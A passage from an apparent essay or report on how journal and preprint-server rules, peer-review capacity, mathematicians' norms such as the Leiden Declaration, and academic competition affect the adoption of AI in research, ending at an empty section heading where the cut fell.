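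arXiv lets researchers use AI as a tool, and most of its restrictions are about carelessness and volume. On 14 May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for all listed authors of any paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover note to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv looks for offenders with a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers.

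*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. Even if enforced, it would hardly slow the soil laboratory, because a second agent could look up every reference before submission.

On 1 October arXiv added a cap of two submissions a month per person. Rejected papers count, since moderators have to read those too. The cap applies only to the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects coauthors in large collaborations to take turns submitting. The ten soil biologists could submit 240 papers a year between them, far more than their incubators could supply data for. A mathematician who works alone with a good agent might well reach the limit. One person would need fifteen and a half years to submit the 372 results that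 OpenAI released in October as separate papers, but 186 employees could do it in a month. A company can also publish papers on its own website.

Boboris calls the cap a stopgap until arXiv has better moderation tools and a clearer idea of how many papers an author with AI can reasonably submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the time volunteer moderators have available now determines how much science enters the record each month, however much people do. That describes the cap fairly, but so far it has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. Growth may have slowed a little, but one month is too short to tell.

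An earlier rule may cause longer delays for the few papers it covers. Avasthi writes that, since autumn 2025, arXiv has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review before being posted. Researchers can post other papers without that wait.

### AI as an author

A laboratory that submits a paper to a journal can't list an AI agent as an author. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) recounts that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, ruled this out in 2023 and told authors to declare their use of AI. *Nature* also excludes AI authors, and *Science* lets authors use AI to help with writing if they declare it. At conferences, which matter more than journals in much of computer science, the rules on disclosure and permitted uses vary, according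 to work by Nahar and colleagues cited in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026).

The ban on AI authors delays almost nothing, because one of the biologists can sign the paper instead. The disagreement is about what the signature should mean. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that the scientists who use them should therefore oversee the agents' work, disclose it and answer questions about it. One objection, which Mirończuk takes from Levy, is that large human collaborations often have no member who can answer for the whole paper either. If their members can still be authors, this seems a poor reason to exclude AI.

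Mirończuk argues that contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own part of a paper, but needn't answer for the whole paper or be able to produce the result unaided. This seems a reasonable standard, but enforcing it would slow research a lot. An AI agent might finish a laboratory's statistics overnight, while the biologist who signs for them might need a week before she could defend them. As long as journals accept signatures without checking that the signers can defend the work, this duty takes authors very little time.

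At least one venue has tried the opposite rule. Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, which He and Bu mention, requires AI to be the first author. If more such venues appear, researchers will have places to publish AI-led papers, though hiring committees may give them little credit for those papers.

### The policies of 5,114 journals

He and Bu, who work at Peking University, tested whether journals' AI policies affect how much authors use AI to write. They collected the policies of 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of a standard journal ranking, and 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, about 70 percent of the journals had a policy:

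| Policy for authors | Journals |
|---|---|
| AI allowed, with disclosure | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| AI forbidden | 27 |
| AI allowed, without disclosure | 2 |

They estimated AI-assisted writing from the adjectives in abstracts, since language models use some adjectives much more than people do. If a word appears in a share h of human abstracts and a share m of AI abstracts, and AI wrote a fraction α of the abstracts in a group, the word's share in the group is

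(1 − α)h + αm

Suppose an adjective appears in 1 percent of human abstracts and 6 percent of AI abstracts. If it appears in 2 percent of a journal's abstracts, α is 20 percent. He and Bu chose the α that best fitted all the adjectives together. This method gives an estimate for a group of papers but can't show whether AI helped with any particular one. Two other methods based on word counts gave very similar trends, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation with the detection tool ZeroGPT was lower, at 0.66, on a much smaller sample.

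AI-assisted writing rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without a policy on it, and the two groups' growth rates didn't differ significantly. It rose fastest in the physical sciences, in countries where English is not the main language, and in journals that publish mostly open-access papers. The physical sciences here include computer science and engineering, which may account for much of that category's rise, since mathematicians' vocabulary had hardly changed by 2025.

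He and Bu also searched 164,579 full texts for statements about AI writing tools. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 had one, or about 0.1 percent. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. By then, roughly 17 percent of papers showed statistical signs of AI writing, about 40 for every one that disclosed it.

Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy. About 70 percent of the journals had one, so the share would be roughly the same even if policies did not encourage disclosure. This comparison assumes that journals with and without policies publish similar numbers of papers, and 76 papers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

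The study's title is a little unfair to the journals. Nearly all the policies allow AI-assisted writing, so there was little reason to expect them to curb it. He and Bu suggest that the policies may be meant to regulate AI use rather than prevent it. Only 27 journals forbid AI, too few for the study to test a ban.

The study also lacks the dates when the policies took effect, so He and Bu couldn't compare the same journal before and after. Some policies may have been too recent to affect papers submitted months earlier. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Some may have introduced the rule while He and Bu were still counting them as journals without a policy, which would make the two groups look more alike.

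More importantly for a forecast of automation, the study measures only writing. Its method can't distinguish a biologist who used AI to correct her grammar from one whose agent wrote the whole paper, and it can't detect an agent that ran the analysis. A journal that banned AI analysis would have even less evidence of violations than one that banned AI writing, because a regression looks the same whether a person or an agent ran it. The evidence is fairly good that disclosure rules haven't slowed AI-assisted writing, but it doesn't show what an enforced ban would do.

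### Why authors stay silent

Disclosure is rare by other counts too. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, only 2.5 percent of which had a disclosure statement. It also cites a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81 percent of whom had used AI in their research. Not all of that use needs disclosing. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, doesn't require authors to report AI use that was limited to editing their language.

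Authors have good reasons not to disclose their use of AI. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 American laypeople were less willing to trust a researcher who had delegated work to a language model than one who had delegated it to a PhD student. The participants didn't know whether anyone had checked the work, and editors might react differently. Still, an author who expects distrust gains little by disclosing when almost nobody else does.

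Some authors may also forget how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who had written partly with AI often couldn't remember a week later which ideas were their own. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that asks authors step by step what they used AI for. In a trial with 31 authors, it produced longer and more complete disclosure statements. A form like this can help people who are willing to disclose, but it doesn't remove the reasons for hiding AI use.

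Besides making policies harder to enforce, this secrecy slows the imitation that spreads new tools.

### The queue for referees

Even a journal with no AI policy at all can become slower when papers become cheap to write, because it still needs people to review them. Suppose the journals in one field receive 1,000 papers a month and have enough referees to review exactly 1,000. Then submissions start to grow by 40 percent a year, arXiv's recent rate, while the number of reviews stays the same. Each month,

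new backlog = old backlog + papers received − papers reviewed

| Time | Papers received per month | Backlog | Wait for a new paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 | none |
| 1 year | 1,400 | 2,500 | 2.5 months |
| 2 years | 1,960 | 10,700 | 11 months |
| 3 years | 2,744 | 27,100 | 27 months |

The wait is the backlog divided by the 1,000 papers that referees can review each month, and it adds to the time a review normally takes. Submissions grow by the same percentage in both years, but the wait grows more than three times as much in the second year as in the first, because each month's excess joins the existing backlog. If submissions then stopped growing, the queue would still grow by 1,744 papers a month.

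Real journals probably won't let their authors wait 27 months. They can reject more papers without review, ask for fewer reports or accept less thorough ones. NIH has already made a similar choice for its review panels, which used to discuss about half of all applications. In the January 2027 round, most panels will discuss only 30 to 35 percent. Applications in the middle third can still get funding without discussion. With the same number of discussions, the panels can handle about one and a half times as many applications, and every application still gets three written critiques.

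NIH began these measures to catch up on meetings it had missed during the shutdown, and now continues them because of the number of applications. So more submissions don't necessarily slow decisions, because reviewers may instead spend less time on each one. A forecaster who looks only at waiting times would miss that change.

The supply of referees isn't completely fixed. If a field's authors each write twice as many papers, journals could ask them for twice as many reviews. But the authors would have to be willing, and the time they save by writing with AI would go into reviewing. Journals could also pay referees. AI could raise the supply with much less time and money than either option.

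### AI as a referee

If AI halved the time a referee spends on each paper, the field in the example could review 2,000 papers a month. Submissions, still growing by 40 percent a year, would reach that number after about two years. This would postpone the shortage, but only AI that can review most papers with little human work would end it.

NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques. Researchers are more divided. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, which Mirończuk cites, more than 60 percent opposed letting AI write the first review report, while 57 percent accepted AI that helps a human referee, for instance by answering questions about the manuscript. Some reviewers already use AI more than the rules allow. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues that found widespread signs of language models in reviews at major AI conferences, and Google DeepMind also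 describes reviewers using AI secretly. Reviewers can therefore probably already produce more reviews than the official rules suggest.

Journals can easily hand some checks to software. In Rockefeller University's *How AI Is Reshaping Scientific Publishing*, Susan King, who runs the university's press, says staff use AI to find duplicated images by comparing those in a submission with those in preprints and published papers. The press also takes part in a shared system that detects papers submitted to two journals at once. An editor can check what the software finds by looking at the two images or the two submissions.

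Judgments about which projects deserve funding are hard to check. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI rejected half the proposals in a call for cybersecurity research before any person read them. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, funded the call. A filter like this halves the number of proposals people have to read. But nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have discovered, so the filter's mistakes stay hidden unless the funder sends a random sample of rejected proposals to human reviewers. Applicants with a similar model could also revise a proposal until the model accepted it, without improving the science.

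A ban on AI reviewing is the rule most likely to cause serious delays, because it limits the supply of reviews while AI raises the number of papers. It is also one of the easiest rules to relax. A funder or journal with a year-long queue can start by letting AI check references and statistics while people still make the decision. Most will probably do this within a few years, though fields where a wrong result could harm patients have reason to move more slowly.

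### Publication, discovery and use

Of these steps, only the grant regularly delays discovery itself in laboratory fields. The soil biologists can't run their incubators without money, however good their agent is. A mathematician whose agent finds a proof for less than $1,000 in computing may not need a grant. A shortage of grants could therefore widen the gap between the two fields even if both faced the same rules about AI.

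The discovery has usually been made by the time a paper reaches a preprint server or a journal, so a delay there mainly holds back publication and credit. That can matter a great deal to a postdoc, a researcher on a short contract who needs a paper before the next job application. If the queue delays her paper by 11 months during a two-year contract, she may leave research and never make the discoveries she would have made later. The delay matters less to the head of the laboratory, who can start the next experiment while waiting.

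A delay in publication holds back other people's work less when they are willing to use unreviewed results. Computer scientists can check a preprint by running the code that comes with it, and mathematicians who have a Lean proof don't need a referee to confirm that the theorem is true. Doctors can't check a claim about a treatment this way, so they have good reason to wait for the review. Slow journals therefore delay the use of results most in fields where results are hardest to verify, and experiments in those fields are often slow too.

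Journals, preprint servers and funders can't slow research that a company funds itself and keeps private. An AI company that pays for its own experiments doesn't need a grant, and it can use the results without posting a preprint or persuading a referee. It can put a better training method into its next model straight away, even if nobody outside the company reads about it for years.

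## Disciplinary norms and the case of mathematics

Some researchers would avoid AI even if every journal, preprint server and funder dropped its rules on it. They may think AI defeats the purpose of their work, or worry about what their colleagues would say. Such norms can delay the adoption of AI. Mathematics is the best field in which to look for these delays, because AI is strongest there and mathematicians have organised a public response.

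### How a norm can slow a tool

Imagine a young mathematician who writes two papers a year on her own and could write four with an AI agent. The committees that will decide on her next job give an AI-assisted paper 40 percent of the usual credit. Her four papers would then be worth 1.6 ordinary ones, so she does better without the agent. In general, if AI multiplies her output by m and each AI-assisted paper earns a fraction c of the usual credit, using AI openly pays only if

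m × c > 1

Better AI raises m, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. If an agent let someone who writes two papers a year write 20, m would be 10, and she would earn more credit by abstaining only if committees gave each AI-assisted paper less than a tenth of the usual credit. A norm enforced through credit therefore weakens as AI improves, unless committees stop counting papers. Committees rarely announce such a discount, so her decision depends on how she expects them to judge her papers.

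She could also use the agent secretly and get full credit for all four papers. Even if she would lose all that credit on discovery, hiding the agent earns her more credit on average than abstaining, as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. An unenforceable penalty for AI use may therefore lead more people to hide their use than to abstain.

Researchers' beliefs about the purpose of their work can slow the adoption of a tool even when using it carries no penalty. Peter Scholze directs a Max Planck institute and has won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, so using AI is unlikely to hurt his career. Yet he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text, according to The Next Web.

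### Use, disclosure, responsibility and understanding

Suppose an agent finds a hard proof overnight. How much of the time saved the mathematician can keep depends on which norm her field has:

| Norm | What it asks of her | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Not to use AI for the mathematics | Everything the agent would have saved |
| Disclosure | To state what the AI did | Minutes |
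| Responsibility | To answer for errors and missing citations | Hours or days of checking, less with a Lean proof |
| Understanding | To be able to explain the argument | Weeks or months |

A Lean proof lets her meet the norm of responsibility without meeting the norm of understanding.

Some mathematicians have organised to abstain from AI. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which launched on 12 September, requires its members to promise publicly that they will not work for AI companies or publish text generated by AI models. Members can also promise to abstain from AI in core mathematical activities, and 654 of the 1,008 members had done so by 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the association had called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also has working groups on hiring and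 journal policy, which could make abstention a condition for getting a job.

### The Leiden Declaration

Far more mathematicians have backed a statement that permits AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing it and published it on 2 June 2026. One of its members, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Sloman (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026) that no other text so short had involved so much debate.

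The declaration contains 23 recommendations. Eleven are for individual mathematicians, who should disclose their use of automated tools, make their papers easy to review, look for earlier work that an AI failed to cite, and provide formal proofs where feasible. Credit and responsibility stay with people. Eight are for mathematical organisations and nonprofit funders. They could require a human description of the central arguments in an AI proof. They should also insist on peer-reviewed publication and support research laboratories that are independent of industry. The last four are for policymakers, who should protect authors' rights, regulate the industry, distrust its hype, and pay for public computing. A separate part calls on companies that work with mathematicians to meet the same standards.

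Leiden University (2026) stresses that the declaration does not call for a ban. Only one recommendation comes close to a restriction, which is that mathematicians should consider whether to use a given tool at all, and whether preserving the field's values is worth a delay in getting results. The recommendation leaves open how long a delay and who decides.

The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global organisation, endorsed the Leiden Declaration, although its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, told colleagues that he did not expect them all to agree with every sentence, as Gizmodo reports. More than 130 people had signed by the time of publication. In August, *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) gave the number as around 3,000, and the declaration's *Signatories* page now lists 4,443.

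Signing the declaration does not commit anyone to abstain from using AI. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* is a case study by mathematicians who used AI in their research. They credit the declaration's practices with improving their understanding of the subject and their relationships with colleagues. Formal proofs from AI don't always help others, though. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that they often don't follow Mathlib's conventions, so nobody can add them to that library for reuse.

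Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that none of the recommendations address how human credit will be diluted as AI proofs come to outnumber human ones. This seems right, since disclosing that a person proved a theorem can't make anyone notice it among hundreds of others.

### What mathematics is for

The case for slowing down depends on the claim that mathematicians' real product is understanding. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this claim in August in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repeatedly revises it, because mathematicians also want solutions to be verified, clearly explained, digested and accepted by other mathematicians, and finally worked into textbooks. AI has mostly sped up solving and verification, so Tao expects proofs to pile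 up at the later stages.

Solving problems used to be a good stand-in for the other goals, because a hard problem usually required a new technique, which attracted students and ended up in a textbook. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An AI company can maximise the number of problems solved without advancing any of the other goals. Tao therefore proposes a strict norm of understanding, under which authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A proof that no human can explain would count as incomplete even if Lean had verified it.

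On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, made the case for human understanding in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They describe famous problems as landmarks that mathematicians use to measure how well they understand their subject. They argue that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They still think AI could enhance real mathematical study. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

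András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, disagrees. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he asks what the public would think of cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but preferred the slow human process because it taught them more. He argues that either the problems mathematicians study matter to the public, in which case keeping AI away from them does harm, or they don't, in which case it is unclear why anyone should pay for the research. He calls a ban meant to preserve a familiar kind of human work "a form of Luddism". He also finds it suspicious that mathematicians gave their best prizes and journal pages to people who solved old problems, but began to call problems mere proxies once AI got good at solving them.

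The suspicion is only partly fair, because the mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994, long before language models, that mathematicians should measure success by whether people understand mathematics better. But Juhász is right about what the field rewarded. The cancer comparison works best for results that people can use without understanding them, and much of pure mathematics is useful mainly to other mathematicians, at least at first. Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered.

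Juhász also wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, and the medallists also see uses for AI. They disagree about whether to hold back an AI proof, or not look for one, until people can keep up. Whoever is right, it matters for forecasting that respected mathematicians are on both sides. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and that all mathematicians will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. A norm of abstention spreads poorly when such respected people openly reject it.

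### Advice on releasing AI proofs

Before its October release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results and received over 600 replies.

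AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

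- search the literature and cite the papers where related ideas first appeared, even if its model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, and formalize it as far as possible;
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

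The company should also pay for the work of understanding the results, but existing nonprofits should decide who gets the money.

AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views were probably more likely to reply. The survey also concerned a single situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. These responses are good evidence that many mathematicians want such a norm, but not that the field as a whole has adopted it.

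OpenAI's October release followed this advice only in part. Outsiders could learn how many problems the model had tried, but most of the results lacked a complete Lean proof. According to Actu Alt Plus, OpenAI is also funding a Simons Foundation programme, which is at least the kind of channel AGMAI had in mind. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this it would have done anyway.

### 152 papers in one week

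What mathematicians sign may differ from what they do. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new paper in two arXiv categories from 14 to 18 September 2026 and looked for a statement about AI. The categories were classical analysis and representation theory, De Bie's own area. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, gives these results:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
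|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

De Bie thinks a third probably understates the use of AI for the mathematics itself. If all the statements are true, the real share is between 35 percent (if none of the authors who made no statement used AI this way) and 91 percent (if all of them did). Among the papers with a statement, 79 percent reported such use. That figure can't be used to estimate AI use in the papers without one, because authors who hadn't used AI had less reason to mention it.

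These two subfields show that AI had become an ordinary tool in at least some of pure mathematics. We can't estimate a figure for all of mathematics from them, since statisticians or specialists in numerical computing may use AI much more or much less. Even for these two categories, a random sample of 152 papers would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The difference between classical analysis, at 37 percent, and representation theory, at 33 percent, could easily be chance.

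A single week cannot show a trend either, and this one was unusual. It began three days after the medallists' declaration and six days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, which may have prompted some authors to add a statement. De Bie's category for mathematical use also ranges from exploring an idea to proving a theorem, so the count measures adoption and is weak evidence of automation.

Still, 40 percent of the papers in De Bie's sample disclosed some use of AI, while in He and Bu's earlier data, from early 2025, 0.43 percent of papers across many fields disclosed using AI writing tools. The studies differ in the papers they cover and the uses they count, but those differences can hardly explain a gap this large. Mathematicians' vocabulary had also barely changed by 2025. Either they took up AI very quickly after that, or many of them used it for help with proofs while still writing their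 own prose.

### Slowed, changed or bypassed

Norms probably slowed AI use among a minority of mathematicians. The 654 people who pledged to abstain are at most a few percent of the world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians. The 3.9 percent of papers that declared no AI use suggest a similar share, though many authors who declared nothing may also have abstained. We can't tell from De Bie's count how much higher AI use would have been without these norms.

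The timing also suggests a limited effect. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) describes colleagues who had insisted that AI was overhyped and that they could carry on in the old ways. Doubt about what AI can do delays adoption, as disapproval does, but one good proof can end the doubt. The organised response came only once AI was solving famous problems, when m was already high and rising.

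Norms have had a clearer effect on how mathematicians use AI. Tao says authors must at all costs avoid using AI covertly to escape their peers' criticism. De Bie emailed the authors, for all 152 papers, to ask for an AI statement or comment on the one they had, and several promised to add one. De Bie also reports that the publisher Springer told the editors of one of its journals that it would make AI statements obligatory for new submissions by the end of 2026.

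Disclosure may even speed up adoption by making AI use easier to imitate. A mathematician who reads that a third of the new papers in her subfield used AI for the mathematics will probably try it. A pledge to abstain works in the opposite direction by showing her that others manage without AI.

But a disclosure norm depends on goodwill, which some authors lack. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were low-quality work that relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of them positive scores after reading its polished first pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another team admitted that it had never read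 its own paper and had submitted it to test whether AI papers could get past human referees. SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but the policy was vague and offenders rarely faced discipline. Kretschmer wants detailed, mandatory disclosure and was surprised by how many colleagues oppose it.

AI companies can bypass the field's norms. They don't apply for jobs in mathematics departments, so losing academic credit does them little harm. Guillen (2026) recounts the clearest case in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. In September, Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough with Levent Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI. The next day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Juhász writes that OpenAI denies having had Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas in its training data, and that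 mathematicians have always scooped one another more than they like to admit. Whether or not the allegations are true, colleagues' disapproval did not delay OpenAI's result.

The Association for Human Mathematics asks its members to pledge not to work for AI companies, because those companies still need mathematicians. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that mathematicians were already leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and several mathematics start-ups. The people who sign the pledge are probably those who were least likely to take such jobs.

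Mathematicians have more influence over what happens to a proof once it exists. The medallists argue that AI's ideas will never come fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them. Suppose a result takes two years to prove and another three to reach the textbooks. If AI cuts the proof to a day but the second stage still takes three years, the whole process becomes only about 1.7 times faster. A norm that mathematicians should understand proofs can therefore delay the use of new mathematics even when it can't delay the theorems. Tao expects AI to get considerably better at explaining proofs but thinks acceptance by the community will remain slow and human. Companies and scientists who only need the theorem to be true may not wait for that acceptance.

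### History and survey research

A norm of understanding could delay AI more in history than in mathematics. Historians argue about what documents mean, and no program can check whether an interpretation of the French Revolution is right. If a company published 400 new interpretations, they would settle nothing until historians found some convincing, so outsiders can't bypass historians as easily as they can bypass mathematicians by proving a theorem. A historian also has to defend her interpretation against colleagues who know the same archive, which is difficult if an AI agent read the documents for her.

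*From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026) reviews 151 papers on language models in the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities. It argues that models miss subtle judgements of value because they take no part in the lived contexts of scientific inquiry. The argument is about the natural sciences, but it applies at least as well to history. It seems less relevant to transcribing or translating old letters, where a historian can compare the output with the page. AI could spread quickly in that work while historians still refuse to let it write their arguments. The low adoption of AI in the humanities so far may be due as much to a shortage of suitable tools as to disciplinary norms.

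Survey researchers have a different problem, because AI can corrupt their evidence. A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a questionnaire as if it were, say, a 60-year-old farmer. Suppose 40 percent of the public support a policy but 48 percent of simulated respondents do. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from a thousand to a hundred thousand shrinks the margin of error from 3 points to 0.3, so the estimate looks far more precise, but it is still 8 points too high. Only a survey of real people, which the simulation was supposed to replace, can reveal the error.

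AI can also distort surveys of real people. If a tenth of the answers to an online poll came from programs that always approve of a policy, 40 percent support among the human respondents would appear as 46 percent. Afroogh and colleagues report, in a discussion of materials science, that language models tend to give generic answers and that small changes in a prompt can alter the output a lot. Either fault would be serious in a survey, which has to capture how people differ.

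A norm that survey answers must come from people therefore protects the field's ability to verify its results. It should last longer than a norm based on credit, because a larger m doesn't weaken it. Even a million AI-generated answers are useless if nobody knows how far off they are. Researchers could still let AI draft questions or sort written answers, since they can check a sample of that work by hand.

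## Whether competition removes the frictions

A researcher who avoids AI on principle still has to compete with colleagues who use it. The main argument that rules and norms won't hold AI back for long starts from this fact:

1. AI gives researchers who use it an advantage, such as more papers or better ones.
2. Rewards depend on how researchers compare with their rivals, because there are more candidates than posts and grants.
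3. Researchers who hold back therefore lose posts, grants or priority (the credit for publishing a discovery first).
4. To avoid these losses they adopt AI too, and the frictions that delayed its use fade.

Profit had a similar effect on the spread of hybrid corn, but a farmer gained from the new seed even if no neighbour planted it. In research, much of the pressure comes from rivals, so its strength can differ between fields that use the same AI.

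### Two candidates for one post

Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a post that each of them values at 10 points. With equal records, each has a 50 percent chance. If only one of them uses AI, that person's chance rises to 80 percent. Using AI costs 2 points, for learning the tool, checking its output and putting up with colleagues' disapproval. Each cell gives Ana's expected points, then Ben's:

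| | Ben abstains | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana abstains | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Ana uses AI | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Ana does better using AI whether Ben abstains (6 points against 5) or uses it too (3 against 2). The same is true for Ben, so both use AI and get 3 points each, although they would have had 5 each if both had abstained. Competition has made them accept the friction but hasn't removed it, so both still lose the 2 points, and neither has a better chance of the post than before.

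In general, a candidate adopts AI if

Δp × V > c

where Δp is how much AI raises the chance of winning, V is the value of the prize and c is the cost of the friction. Here 0.3 × 10 is 3, which is more than 2. If c were 4, both would abstain.

The result depends on there being only one post. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the academic job market, similarly assumes that prestigious journals have a fixed number of slots. In the model, when AI makes good papers easier to write, the journals raise their standards, and researchers spend the time they saved on longer and more complex papers just to keep the same chances of being published.

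### A field of a hundred

In the table, c does not depend on how many people use AI. In a real field, the first person to use AI may look like a cheat and the last to avoid it may look slow, so each person's decision depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before joining them is worthwhile for that person.

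A researcher's threshold is the number of others who must be using AI before that researcher starts. If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with a threshold of 0 starts alone. That is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1, the two of them are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 use AI.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still starts, but nobody else will join a single user, so adoption stalls at 1 percent. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey of attitudes to detect.

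Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that adoption reaches all N members of a group if and only if, for every L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. In the stalled field this condition fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

Real people are less rigid, so Macy and Evtushenko also tried a version in which a person with threshold T acts with probability

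1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

when L percent of the group are already acting. With m = 0.2, a researcher with a threshold of 2 who sees one user has a 45 percent chance of adopting in each round. The stalled field has two such researchers, so it will probably get moving again soon. Someone who is waiting for half the field has a chance of only about 1 in 18,000. One missing enthusiast is therefore a short delay, but a field in which nearly everyone waits for a majority can stay stuck for a long time even if most of its members would like to use AI.

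### Papers and grants

It is hard to establish whether AI users have an advantage. In 2025 a team led by Keigo Kusumegi linked AI use to increases in the number of preprints authors posted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) gives the increases as 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, a server for the social sciences.

The team dated each author's adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method can produce an apparent gain when output hasn't changed. By definition, the month before the first flag contains no flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with ordinary random variation, and the detector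 flags 30 percent of papers at random. The month before the first flag will average 0.7 papers. Output then returns to 1, which looks like an increase of 43 percent. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got an effect about as large.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied with comparisons that avoid this problem. Researchers whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023 posted 17 to 25 percent more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. A more conservative method gave an increase of about 7 percent. The team doesn't claim that AI caused either increase, since researchers chose whether and when to adopt it. Both figures also predate capable research agents.

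For grants, the advantage depends on the funder. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential proposals from two large American universities to compare proposals by the same investigator. At NIH, a proposal with a lot of AI-assisted writing was about 4 percentage points more likely to win than one with little. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), there was no significant difference. The NIH result is a correlation too, because investigators may have used AI more on proposals they worked harder on. But only about 13 percent of applications succeed, so even a suspected advantage of 4 points is hard for applicants to ignore.

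### The careers of AI users

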